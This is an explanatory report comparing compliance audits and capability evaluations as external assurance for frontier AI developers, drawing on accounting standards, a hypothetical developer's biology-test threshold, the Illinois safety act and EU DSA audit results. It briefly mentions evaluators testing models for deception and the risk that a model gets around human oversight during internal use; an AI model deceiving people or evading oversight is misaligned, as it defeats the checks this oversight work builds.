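# Compliance audits and capability evaluations as external assurance for AI

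## What does an auditor check, and what does a model evaluator measure?

External assurance is a check by an independent outsider, meant to give other people grounds to trust a claim. Investors rely on it when they read a company's accounts, as do shoppers when they buy a kettle with a safety mark. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models currently available, make similar claims. They may say that a new model gives no real help to someone who wants to build a weapon, or that staff tested it before release. Most people with a stake in these claims cannot check them because the company holds the evidence.

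An outsider with access can do two kinds of check. In a compliance audit, an auditor examines whether the developer met stated obligations and issues an opinion. In a capability evaluation, an evaluator tests what the model can do, including dangerous tasks, and reports a finding. A developer can do well in one and badly in the other, so when a lawmaker or customer asks only for "an independent check", it is unclear which they want.

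The claims appear mostly in two kinds of company document. One is the safety framework, a developer's published set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks, which some laws call a frontier AI framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 companies had one in May 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The risks are typically catastrophic, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes the usual procedure as having two stages. Staff first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether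 it can accept the remaining risk.

A system card is a developer's report on the properties and risks of a new model or product. Unlike a framework, which is a promise about conduct, it describes a product. System cards often mention outside testers, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers often leave out the methods and sometimes even the testers' names.

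### Who makes the claim, who checks it, who relies on it

Accountants have the most settled vocabulary for this work. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information, every engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party answers for what is being examined. The practitioner gathers evidence about it and states a conclusion. The intended users make decisions based on that conclusion. For a frontier model, these are the developer, the auditor or evaluator, and a group that includes regulators, business customers, insurers and members of the public. The practitioner cannot also be the responsible party or a user. The developer may be one of the users, but not the only one, and consulting work for its managers does not count as assurance.

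The developer may, however, pay for the check. ICAEW's *three party relationship*, a guide from the English chartered accountants' institute, allows either the responsible party or the users to hire the practitioner, who must demonstrate independence in both cases. Anyone may read an assurance report on a company's website, so under the same guide the practitioner should take the job only if a typical user is identifiable. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the criteria suit the reader. This bears on AI because it is harder to write a report for everyone whom a pandemic might kill than for investors, who are easily identified as typical users.

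ISO, the international standards body, classifies checks by who carries them out. A manufacturer or supplier is the first party, a user or purchaser is the second, and an independent body is the third. ISO (2025) applies this scheme to auditing in a draft guide, where internal audits are first-party and audits of a company's suppliers are second-party. Only third-party checks are external assurance, which excludes a developer's own biology test (first-party) and a bank's trial of a model before buying it (second-party).

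A company that grades its own work has an interest in the grade, so outsiders have more reason to believe a third party. But third parties usually see less of the model than the developer's staff do. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had the same access to a model as any ordinary customer, and only a few got early or privileged access.

### The two forms side by side

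| | Compliance audit | Capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | What the developer did | What a model can do |
| Yardstick | Obligations in a law, a contract or a safety framework | Performance on tasks, often against human experts or a danger threshold |
| Evidence | Documents, interviews, records, samples | The model's outputs under test |
| Product | An opinion | A finding |
| Timing | Usually a past period, such as a year | One version of a model, often shortly before release |
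| Typical practitioner | An accounting or specialist audit firm | A technical organisation such as METR or Apollo Research, or a government institute |

The distinction between checking compliance and measuring predates AI. ISO's *conformity assessment* page distinguishes certification, in which an independent body gives written assurance that a product or process meets specific requirements, from testing, which determines one or more characteristics of an object, usually in a laboratory. Its example of testing is a blood test. A laboratory can measure a patient's cholesterol accurately without knowing whether the patient kept to a prescribed diet, which a dietician could judge from shopping receipts without knowing the cholesterol level.

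An auditor needs criteria for judging the subject of the audit, and the choice of criteria can determine the result. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition of the standard uses customer satisfaction as an example. One assessor might count the complaints that a firm resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, and another might count repeat purchases within three months. Both would nominally be measuring customer satisfaction, but they could easily reach different conclusions. For an AI developer, the criteria come from a statute or from the company's own framework.

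Auditors' evidence is mostly about people and paperwork. They make inquiries, inspect records, watch procedures, recalculate figures and sometimes repeat a procedure themselves. Homewood and colleagues arrange the sources for a frontier developer by depth. Organisation charts and board minutes show how the company intends to govern itself, internal reports and approval emails show whether the procedures exist, and staff interviews and walkthroughs show whether anyone follows them. System logs and test results are the deepest and most confidential sources. One method they describe is to break each promise into controls, which are concrete measures that a reviewer can confirm are in place. A promise to keep a safety argument up to date after release might become two designated monitors, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each launch. The reviewer then tests a random set of controls.

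An evaluator needs access to the model. Some evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Others use red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and try to provoke harmful behaviour, changing their approach as they go. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort put into getting a model to show its full ability. The evaluator then reports a finding such as "this version solved 14 of 20 tasks under these conditions". This closely resembles an agreed-upon procedures engagement in accounting, where the practitioner reports factual findings and draws no conclusion from them. However, the client in such an engagement helps to settle the procedures, whereas an independent evaluator may well choose the tests alone.

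Hiring an outsider to test a model does not always produce assurance. The Frontier Model Forum lists three uses for third-party assessors. They can confirm the developer's own work by repeating tests or reviewing the methods, test the safety claims with their own methods, or supply expertise or staff that the internal team lacks. The Forum says this third use has less to do with evaluating safety claims. Its report excludes regulatory compliance assessments and broader AI auditing, which suggests that developers treat these as a separate field.

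Different people work in compliance auditing and model evaluation. Homewood and colleagues rated the large accounting firms high on compliance work and low on AI expertise. They rated evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research high on AI expertise and low on compliance work, with no experience of compliance reviews. These ratings are their own judgement rather than a measured record, but they match what outsiders were doing for frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues found that third-party work concentrated on capabilities and, increasingly, on tendencies such as deception, with comparatively little attention to how companies govern risk. Most of it also assessed systems at a single point in time, and companies often updated their systems without inviting anyone back.

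### One developer, checked twice

Tarn, a hypothetical developer, promises in its safety framework to run a biology test before each release. If a model scores above a set mark, a safety committee must approve extra safeguards before anyone outside the company can use the model.

The auditor begins with a list of the year's releases. She takes it from the product logs rather than from the safety team, because a team that forgot to test a model may also have forgotten to list it. For each release in her sample, she looks for a test report, compares its date with the launch date, and checks that the report covers the version that was released. If a score passed the mark, she reads the committee's minutes and asks engineers when the safeguards went live. She may also recompute a score from the raw answers. She then gives an opinion on whether Tarn kept its promise over the year, at a level of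 assurance that depends on how much work she has done.

The evaluator asks for the model, and preferably also for a version not trained to refuse dangerous requests, since refusals can hide what the model can do. He has it find the mistake in a laboratory protocol, or plan the steps at which novices tend to fail, and biologists score its answers against those of trained people. He then tries to get the same help from the public version. These tests don't cover how Tarn manages safety, so he may not learn that it has a safety committee.

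Here, Tarn's model counts as dangerous if, as released, it gives meaningful help towards a biological weapon, and as safe if it does not. This definition is narrower than capability, because a very capable model with good safeguards may still be safe. Compliance and safety can combine in four ways.

**Compliant and safe.** Tarn runs the test on time, the score is low, and the model really is of no use to a weapon-maker. The auditor reports that Tarn complied and the evaluator reports that the model is safe, but neither could have established the other's finding.

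A company can comply with its own framework and still release a dangerous model. Suppose that the biology test is a quiz on textbook facts about pathogens. Tarn runs it before every launch, each model scores below the threshold, and the auditor correctly gives a clean opinion, but the model can still guide a beginner through the lab work. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as a current problem in test design and says a reviewer should ask whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to create a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. The auditor has made no mistake, because Tarn promised to run a test but made no promise about its quality. Homewood and colleagues therefore distinguish a compliance review from an adequacy review, in which the reviewer asks whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough for the risk. To conduct an adequacy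 review, Tarn's auditor would need criteria for a good biology test, and someone with the evaluator's knowledge would have to write them.

A developer can be non-compliant even when its model is safe. Suppose Tarn skips a required test for a small, weak model because its staff know the model is harmless. The evaluator finds nothing dangerous, but the auditor still reports a breach. The breach matters because the same staff will handle the next, stronger model, and the evaluator's finding about the weak model gives little assurance about that one.

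In the **non-compliant and dangerous** case, Tarn launches before testing. Two weeks later a score comes in above the mark, and nobody tells the committee. The evaluator can discover the dangerous ability but may not learn that Tarn already knew of it, and the auditor can find the unreported score but may be unable to judge how serious it is. A regulator deciding whether to order a fix, impose a fine or do both would want all of this information.

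### A word with too many meanings

Writers on AI seldom use separate names for compliance audits and capability evaluations. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and analysed 58 on audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. They chose to accept whatever each document called an audit, then compared the results with practice in aerospace, where auditors are independent and work to a standard. Nearly three quarters of the documents used an internal approach, over half specified no explicit auditor role, and fewer than one in twenty referred to an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues concluded that these audits look more like evaluations, "which are not equivalent". About two thirds of the documents were proposals, not reports of completed work, so the figures are better evidence of how researchers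 use the word "audit" than of what auditors do in practice.

Other authors define "audit" differently. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, reserve the term for checks on the technology and its outcomes, usually after release, and use "assurance" for a broader, more constructive examination that also covers the process. They credit the distinction to business accounting, though it fits poorly with accounting standards, which treat an audit of accounts as one kind of assurance. For Brundage and colleagues, a frontier AI audit includes both verifying a company's claims and evaluating its systems and practices. Their scale of AI Assurance Levels shows how far a reader can trust the result. Homewood and colleagues use "compliance audit" for legal obligations and prefer "review" for voluntary ones.

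"Evaluation" also has no single agreed meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines it as any systematic assessment of an AI system, but notes that some people use it to mean only benchmarks and that organisations use "evals" in different ways.

From here on, a compliance audit is an examination of whether an organisation met obligations set by statute or by the developer's own framework, and it ends in an opinion. A capability evaluation is a technical test of what a model can do, including red-teaming. An external evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that carries out such a test. "Audit" on its own means a compliance audit, and a test of a model is an evaluation even if a company or legislature calls it an audit.

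## When can an auditor give a verifiable opinion?

Most people who rely on an audit opinion never see the evidence behind it. If an auditor reports that Tarn, the hypothetical developer, kept its promises, a customer gets the auditor's conclusion and a summary of the work, but not the minutes, logs and interviews. The customer needs some reason to think the conclusion follows from that evidence. An opinion is usually considered verifiable if another competent auditor, with the same evidence and criteria, would reach much the same conclusion, whether or not anyone ever repeats the work.

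The test comes mainly from the international assurance standard, ISAE 3000 (Revised). Criteria must let different practitioners evaluate the same thing with reasonably consistent results, because otherwise any conclusion is open to individual interpretation. The auditor must also keep a file that would let an experienced practitioner with no earlier connection to the job understand the procedures, the results and the main judgements. A regulator who doubted the opinion could give that file to a second firm.

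Under *AT Section 101*, an attestation standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator that oversees auditors of listed companies, competent people who use the same criterion should ordinarily obtain "materially similar measurements". If the criteria are too subjective or vague for that, the auditor should not do the work. The PCAOB's *AT Section 601* applies the same condition to opinions on internal controls over compliance, which are an organisation's procedures for making sure its staff follow the rules. The PCAOB accepts that auditors will sometimes disagree because the work takes judgement, and that forecasts leave more room for disagreement than the past return on a known set of investments. An opinion is no longer verifiable, however, when the disagreement is about what the duty means.

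ISAE 3000 is a general standard that auditors can apply to subjects as different as compliance with a law and the value for money of a hospital's emergency department. The main attestation standards of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, are also based on it, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued*. Some subjects eventually get a standard of their own, such as sustainability reports, whose standard takes effect on 15 December 2026, according to guidance from the board that writes the international standards (IAASB, 2025).

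### The five qualities of suitable criteria

Before accepting an engagement under ISAE 3000, an auditor has to establish that the criteria are suitable, that the intended users can see them, and that she can expect to get the evidence she needs. Suitable criteria have five qualities:

- Relevance: the criteria produce information that helps users make their decisions. The length of Tarn's test reports would be easy to measure, but it would not help anyone decide whether to trust a model.
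- Completeness: the criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions. A testing rule that covers public releases but ignores models already in use by Tarn's staff may have a gap of this kind.
- Reliability: different practitioners get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. "Scores at least 60 out of 100" is reliable in this sense, and "performs worryingly well" is not.
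- Neutrality: the criteria are free from bias. Tarn would fall short here if it picked only tests on which its staff already knew the model would do badly.
- Understandability: the intended users can make sense of the result.

The PCAOB lists four attributes instead of five: objectivity, measurability, completeness and relevance. Objectivity corresponds closely to neutrality, and measurability to reliability. Understandability is not on the list, but if outsiders would probably misunderstand the criteria, the auditor must restrict her report to the parties who understand them. A restricted report on a frontier model might satisfy the developer and one large customer but give the public no assurance.

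How much weight each quality deserves is a matter of judgement, but under ISAE 3000 vague descriptions of expectations never count as suitable criteria. Auditors may presume that criteria are suitable if they come from a law, or from a recognised expert body that followed a transparent process, unless something suggests otherwise. They can't presume this about criteria that a company writes for itself, so they have to assess those criteria.

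### Reasonable and limited assurance

An auditor can provide either reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence. Limited assurance is a lower level, and the auditor words her conclusion to reflect that. American accountants call the work for reasonable assurance an examination and the work for limited assurance a review.

| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
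|---|---|---|
| Work | Assess the risks of material error, study the relevant internal controls, and test the controls she relies on | Identify where material errors are likely and look there, mostly through questions and comparisons, with smaller samples |
| Confidence | High, though short of certainty | Substantially lower, but enough to be meaningful to users |
| Wording | "In our opinion, Tarn complied in all material respects" | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that Tarn did not comply" |

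Both conclusions depend on materiality, the size or kind of error that would change the decisions of those who rely on the opinion. Even reasonable assurance leaves some risk that the conclusion is wrong, because auditors test samples, controls sometimes fail, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Auditors do not usually put a number on the level of assurance, so reasonable assurance does not mean, for example, a 95% probability that the developer complied.

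For limited assurance on Tarn's biology testing, the auditor might interview the safety team, compare the number of test reports with the number of launches, and read a few of the reports. For reasonable assurance, she would also check the launch list against the product logs and confirm that the release system blocks untested models. Even for limited assurance, if she finds something that suggests a material error, such as nine reports for ten launches, she has to keep working until she can say whether there is one.

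The AICPA is revising its rules on both levels of assurance. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026), an article by AICPA staff, explains that a review requires the same kind of evidence as an examination but less of it. Under the proposals, as in existing practice, an auditor can never rely only on questions to staff. If the subject is not numerical, making it impracticable to compare figures, the auditor must use another procedure as well. Much of a safety framework consists of duties that can't be compared as figures, so an auditor giving a limited opinion on one would probably have to inspect documents. The changes would apply from 15 June 2029 if the AICPA adopts them, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026).

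Limited assurance is cheaper and quicker, so it is attractive to a company that releases models every few months. But under ISAE 3000, the worse the consequences of a wrong conclusion, the more assurance users need, and in some cases only reasonable assurance would be meaningful to them. Catastrophic risk seems to be one of those cases. In a letter about reviews of sustainability reports, the audit agency of the US Congress opposes adding extra work to the reviews, partly because readers might think they were getting more assurance than other reviews give (GAO, 2026). If a review gives too little assurance, the agency wants an examination instead.

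Limited assurance does not make up for bad criteria either. If competent people applying the same criteria could not reach similar results in an examination, the PCAOB considers a review inappropriate too, and the international rule is the same. An auditor who fails to find enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason.

### Qualified opinions, adverse opinions and disclaimers

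When an auditor cannot give a clean opinion, the form of her report depends on what went wrong and how far the problem spreads. ISAE 3000 calls a problem "pervasive" if it is not confined to specific aspects of the subject or affects a substantial proportion of it.

If she finds a material breach that is not pervasive, she gives a qualified opinion, which states that Tarn complied "except for" the matter she describes. One late publication among several punctual ones might lead to a qualified opinion. If the breach is pervasive, for example because Tarn ignored its threshold for every model it released, she gives an adverse opinion, which states that Tarn did not comply.

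Sometimes the auditor lacks evidence because a server failure destroyed the records of one release, or because Tarn refuses to show her any test results. The lost records could lead to a qualified opinion if she cannot get the evidence another way. The refusal would probably lead to a disclaimer of opinion, a statement that the auditor can reach no conclusion. A disclaimer leaves the reader with no assurance that the developer followed a rule, though it does not mean that the developer broke it.

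The auditor may also withdraw where the law allows. Under the AICPA proposals, an auditor conducting a review would normally withdraw when the missing evidence could hide errors that are both material and pervasive, and could issue a disclaimer only if withdrawal were impracticable. GAO objects to the word "practicable" because it could leave government auditors unsure when they may withdraw. Outsiders have reason to prefer a disclaimer, because they can learn from it that evidence was missing, while an auditor who withdraws may leave no public report.

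An agreed-upon procedures engagement avoids the problem because the auditor reports findings without giving an opinion. The agreed steps might include comparing the approval date of every framework change with the date it appeared on the website, and listing the gaps in days. The reader then decides whether the gaps matter. This works well for a regulator who knows which facts it wants, but less well for the public, because a developer can agree to steps that avoid its weak spots. In an assurance engagement, the auditor chooses the procedures and may need to add more if she learns something unexpected.

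### Three duties for a frontier developer

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains three duties that differ greatly in how well an auditor can check them. A large developer must publish a materially changed safety framework within 30 days, with a justification. It must comply with its framework, including the capability thresholds it defines there. The framework must also describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. In the table, the internal-use duty means the broader duty to manage this risk.

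| | Publish changes within 30 days | Follow its own threshold | Manage catastrophic risk from internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Good: users need the current rules | Good only if the threshold tracks a real danger | Good |
| Completeness | Good, once "material" change has a clear meaning | Depends on which models, tests and consequences the framework covers | Poor: no list of measures and no acceptable level of risk |
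| Reliability | Good: mostly a comparison of dates | Good for a fixed score, poor for a phrase such as "substantial help" | Poor: auditors could disagree about what "manage" requires |
| Neutrality | Good | Doubtful: the developer sets the mark | Doubtful: someone has to supply the missing standard |
| Understandability | Good | Mixed: readers may mistake the mark for a safety limit | Poor: readers will give the words different meanings |
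| Possible opinion | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance if the wording is precise | None on the whole duty, but possible on specific controls |

#### Publishing a changed framework

Suppose Tarn's board approves a new threshold on 1 March and the company publishes it on 12 April. The auditor can establish the first date from the board minutes and the second from an outside archive of the website. Documents are generally more reliable than recollections, and evidence from outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. Publication took 42 days, so Tarn was late. If Tarn published its other changes that year on time, a qualified opinion would fit.

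The auditor still has to judge which changes are material. She should take her list of changes from Tarn's document system, because the website will not show changes the company never published. She can confirm that Tarn gave a justification, but the duty contains no criteria for a good one. Even so, a second auditor with the same records would very probably agree with her about the 42 days.

#### Following the developer's own threshold

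Here, whether the auditor can give a verifiable opinion depends on how Tarn drafts its framework. Suppose the framework requires the safety committee to approve extra safeguards before release if a model scores at least 60 out of 100 on a named biology test, taking the best of three attempts. The auditor can check the score, the model version and the approval date against records, which supports reasonable assurance.

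If the framework instead has Tarn take "appropriate measures" when a model gives "substantial help" to a novice, two competent auditors could read the same test report and disagree about whether the duty applied. The criterion is therefore unsuitable at both levels of assurance. An auditor who notices this before accepting the engagement should ask Tarn to fix the wording, and decline if Tarn will not. If she notices only after accepting, she has to consider withdrawing. If she stays, she must give a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion or a disclaimer.

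She may still be able to audit part of the promise. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor can give an opinion on one aspect of a subject if suitable criteria exist for that aspect, though her report may have to make clear that it does not cover the rest. She might confirm that Tarn's biologists recorded a judgement on every model and that the committee signed each one, without giving an opinion on whether each judgement was right.

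#### Managing risk from internal use

Developers use models before release, for example to write code for the next model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found that external assurance largely did not cover the risks of this use. It also found little evidence that assurance covered compliance with safety frameworks.

The Illinois text defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It sets no acceptable probability for that harm. One auditor might think that Tarn manages the risk if it logs every use of an unreleased model. Another might expect Tarn to prove that no model could disable the logs. Both have read the evidence correctly but are applying different standards. The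 duty also covers future risk, for which evidence tends to be weaker, while an opinion on a process covers only the period under audit.

Read strictly, the Act requires only that the framework describe an approach and that the developer comply with it. An auditor can easily confirm that the description exists, but this is of little use. Checking whether Tarn followed the description is more useful, and the more precise the description is, the easier this is to verify. Gomez and colleagues give examples of controls around a model that auditors could examine, such as access restrictions on unreleased models, monitoring of their use and incident response. If Tarn promises that only named staff will have access, that the system will log every session, and that a reviewer will look at every alert within 24 hours, an auditor can test each promise. She could then give reasonable assurance on the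 three controls, and her report should state that she gives no opinion on whether they are sufficient.

If a law requires an opinion on the broad duty, the auditor may have to accept the work, but she cannot claim that she did it under ISAE 3000. She can give a separate conclusion on each duty, with a different level of assurance for each. This is safer than a single statement on overall compliance, because readers could easily take a clean result on publication dates as reassurance about internal use, which is far more serious. Auditors of large online platforms faced similar difficulties with broadly worded duties under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA).

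### When the developer writes the criteria

A precise threshold makes an audit reliable, but the developer still chooses where to set it. Suppose independent biologists think a model becomes dangerous at a score of about 40 on Tarn's test, and Tarn has set its threshold at 60. A new model scores 55, so Tarn releases it without extra safeguards. The auditor correctly reports, as any competent auditor would, that Tarn followed its threshold. This opinion is verifiable, but readers learn almost nothing from it about whether the model is safe.

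Auditing rules allow clients to write their own criteria. The PCAOB text requires the auditor to test such criteria against the four attributes, but the client decides whether they suit its purposes. ISAE 3000 is somewhat stricter and treats criteria written for one engagement as unsuitable if they make the report misleading to its intended users. The auditor should also consider who chose the criteria and how much room there was for bias. The engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped choose them. If the auditor discovers after accepting the engagement that biased criteria have materially and pervasively distorted the result, she can give an adverse opinion.

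The auditor could use these powers against Tarn's mark of 60 only if she knew that 40 was the better figure, and few auditors know enough biology to judge that. She can hire an expert after checking the expert's competence and any ties to Tarn, but she alone remains responsible for the conclusion. The board that writes the international standards has amended the rules on outside experts, including those in ISAE 3000, for assurance engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2026).

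A statute that orders a developer to comply with its own framework seems to give an auditor only weak grounds for presuming that the framework's criteria are suitable. The auditor might argue that the law has adopted the framework, but the reason to trust criteria in a law is that the legislature examined them. Here it told the developer to set a threshold and did not examine the figure.

Defenders of self-written criteria reasonably reply that outsiders can criticise published criteria and press the company to tighten them. Because Tarn's mark of 60 is public, biologists can explain why it is too high, and journalists can ask why a competitor uses 40. Without the audit, these critics could not know whether Tarn's staff applied the published figure. The Illinois publication duty also helps, since a developer that loosens its threshold must publish the change and a justification within 30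 days.

But the reply depends on critics who know enough to object and a company with some reason to listen. Tarn could raise its mark from 60 to 80, publish a justification, and receive clean opinions before and after. A company that fears a qualified opinion also has an incentive to replace demanding commitments with ones it can easily keep. Publication therefore exposes a weak threshold without strengthening it. If an outside group of experts set the criteria after public comment, the developer would no longer choose them, and the PCAOB ordinarily treats such criteria as suitable. Until they exist, someone has to review whether the threshold is adequate, which Homewood and colleagues treat as separate from a compliance review.

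### Can a test result be the subject of an opinion?

An auditor might give an opinion on the model itself rather than on the developer's promises. The standards allow for this, since the PCAOB lists performance and physical characteristics, along with compliance with laws, as possible subjects of an attest engagement.

ISAE 3000 allows two arrangements. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor, usually the company, measures the subject, and the auditor checks the result. Tarn would report a score of 55, and the auditor would give an opinion on whether the score was correct. In a direct engagement, the auditor measures the subject herself and presents the result with her conclusion. The American version, a direct examination, does not require the client to measure anything or make a written claim, though the client must still accept responsibility for the subject. CPA Practice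 Advisor (2020) expected it to be useful for new and complex subjects that many companies lack the expertise to measure. American accountants cannot use it for compliance work, which has its own section in the AICPA standards. A model's performance has no such section and may well qualify.

Opinions that claim more are harder to verify. "This version scored 55 on this test" can meet the standard if the test protocol fixes the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring rules. The protocol should also state how large a difference counts as agreement, because a model's answers can vary from run to run. Another auditor could then repeat the test, probably with an external evaluator as her expert, and get a similar score. "This model is below the danger mark" adds a judgement about where danger begins, so any weakness in the threshold also weakens the opinion. No score can establish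 that "this model cannot help anyone to build a biological weapon", because another team might get more out of the same model by trying harder.

An opinion on a score also goes out of date quickly. Gomez and colleagues judged that assurance about a model's behaviour loses its value faster than assurance about company governance, because new model designs, prompting methods and ways to defeat safeguards keep appearing. The auditor's opinion should therefore state the model version and test date, and anyone using a later version would need a new test.

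## What did the mandatory audits of online platforms establish?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large technology companies to undergo yearly audits. Auditors have had to give opinions on whether companies meet precise duties, such as acknowledging reports of illegal content, and very open-ended ones, such as reducing risks to elections. The Illinois duties for frontier developers also range from precise to open-ended, so the DSA audits are useful evidence of how auditors handle both kinds.

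### What the law requires

The audits are compulsory for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as "very large". Under Article 37 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the company must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the DSA's duties and any codes of conduct it has signed. The company must give the auditor access to data and premises. After the audit, it has a month to adopt a plan for carrying out the auditor's recommendations, and it may reject a recommendation if it explains why. Companies have three months after the audit to publish the report, according to an official summary on EUR-Lex.

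The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). They require reasonable assurance, so the cheaper limited kind is not an option. The auditor reaches one of three conclusions on each duty:

- Positive: the company complied.
- Positive with comments: the company complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the benchmarks that the company uses to measure its own compliance.
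- Negative: the company did not comply.

The auditor then gives an overall opinion on the same three-grade scale. If she cannot reach a conclusion, she must explain why, which amounts to a disclaimer.

Under the regulation, the auditor must always analyse information, such as documentation and logs, and test the company's internal controls. She has to test compliance itself, for example by experimenting on an algorithm, only if she has "reasonable doubts" or thinks a test necessary. Doubts may come from her own scepticism, outside indications such as official reports, or events during the audit. The preamble suggests methods such as adversarial testing and collecting data from the live service, but an auditor who has no doubts can largely avoid them.

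These rules will soon apply to ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Stricter EU oversight targets ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under new legal powers* (2026). The first audited period begins four months after designation, and the auditor must finish within a year of the period's start. OpenAI's first DSA audit is therefore due by about the end of 2027.

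### Three cycles of opinions

The European Commission expected publication of the audit reports to bring "a step-change" in the platforms' transparency and accountability. The first reports came out in late 2024 and covered 19 services. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of these audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert's review of all 19 for the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam.

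Every first-cycle report except Wikipedia's included at least one negative conclusion, according to the Dutch magazine Compact (2026). Under the regulation, that should make 18 of the 19 overall opinions negative. A chart in KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) puts the number at 16, or 84%. The two figures are compatible if auditors gave two services no overall opinion. KPMG (2025) found comments, negative conclusions or disclaimers in every report.

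KPMG counted 23 reports in the second cycle, of which 19 had a negative overall opinion. Stripchat, a pornography site, received the only positive opinion, and Snapchat received the only "positive with comments". Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because the Commission had so many open investigations into them. Temu and XNXX had published no report by December 2025.

Some companies had not yet published their third-cycle reports as of 1 December 2026, according to Scott and Jahangir's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026), so it is too early for a full count. The third cycle also adds the EU's code of conduct on disinformation to the audits, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

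KPMG sees steady improvement. Between the first and second cycles, the share of individual duties with a negative conclusion fell from 11% to 6%, and the share with a positive one rose from 72% to 79%. But KPMG audits platforms itself, including TikTok, so it is partly describing its own work and its clients. The percentages also seem to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, since the three grades add up to 100% in each year. If an auditor moves from a negative conclusion to no conclusion, the percentages improve even if the platform has changed nothing. This could easily have happened with X, formerly Twitter, which had negative conclusions on risk management in the first cycle and, after changing auditors, none on any duty in the second.

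### How one failure makes an opinion negative

A negative conclusion on any duty automatically makes the overall opinion negative, however minor the duty and however many others the company met. A large platform has dozens of duties, and the auditor of X counted 75. If a company had an independent 6% chance of failing each of 75 duties, it would have only about a 1% chance of meeting them all. Real failures tend to cluster, so the figure is only illustrative, but it explains how 94% of conclusions can be favourable while nearly every overall opinion is negative.

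The rule also removes the accountants' distinction between qualified and adverse opinions, because both count as "negative" under the DSA. EY's 2025 audit of the Google Play app store, published by Google (2025), therefore has the heading "Qualified (Negative) Opinion". Under the report's key, a partial breach that Google fixed during the audited period also counts as negative.

The conclusions on individual duties are therefore more useful, although comparing companies on them also requires care. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in the first cycle but the highest share of any service in the second. Its auditor gave conclusions on whole articles of the law, and KPMG applied each conclusion to every duty within the article, so one failure could count several times.

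In the first cycle, most platforms failed the audit as a whole but did not fail on the systemic-risk duties at the centre of the law. Article 34 requires platforms to assess the risks their services pose to society, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to public health, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. Albert found mostly "positive" and "positive with comments" conclusions on these two articles. Only X received negative conclusions, while AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received disclaimers.

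### Copied criteria and thin testing

In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel, who read most of the first-cycle reports, doubted that their favourable conclusions on systemic risk were well founded. He had expected auditors to explain what each duty requires, for example how often a user must post illegal content before it counts as "frequently". In its audit of Facebook, EY instead copied the text of the law into the space for audit criteria and sometimes added the definition that Facebook's managers used. Holznagel found no case in which EY gave its own interpretation of the law or called a definition inadequate. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, excluded opinions on legal interpretation.

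This practice continued in the second cycle. In the Google Play audit, Google's managers are responsible for interpreting the law and developing benchmarks. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* gives X the same responsibility. Its criterion for the duty to have a contact point for authorities repeats the wording of the duty. That does little harm when the duty is so plain, but the requirement for "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risk is as open to interpretation as the Illinois duty to manage catastrophic risk.

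The regulation is partly to blame, because it requires auditors to base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. According to its preamble, if a platform meets those benchmarks and the auditor merely has remarks on them, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". EY could reasonably read this as permission to accept its client's definitions. Holznagel replies that the benchmarks can only provide a way to measure compliance, because Article 37 requires the auditor to assess compliance with the DSA, not with the platform's interpretation of it. He accepts that auditors who interpret the law will sometimes disagree, as courts do, and regards this as an advantage. Such disagreement makes an audit opinion harder to verify, but auditors who avoid it by adopting the client's definition have not checked whether that definition is right.

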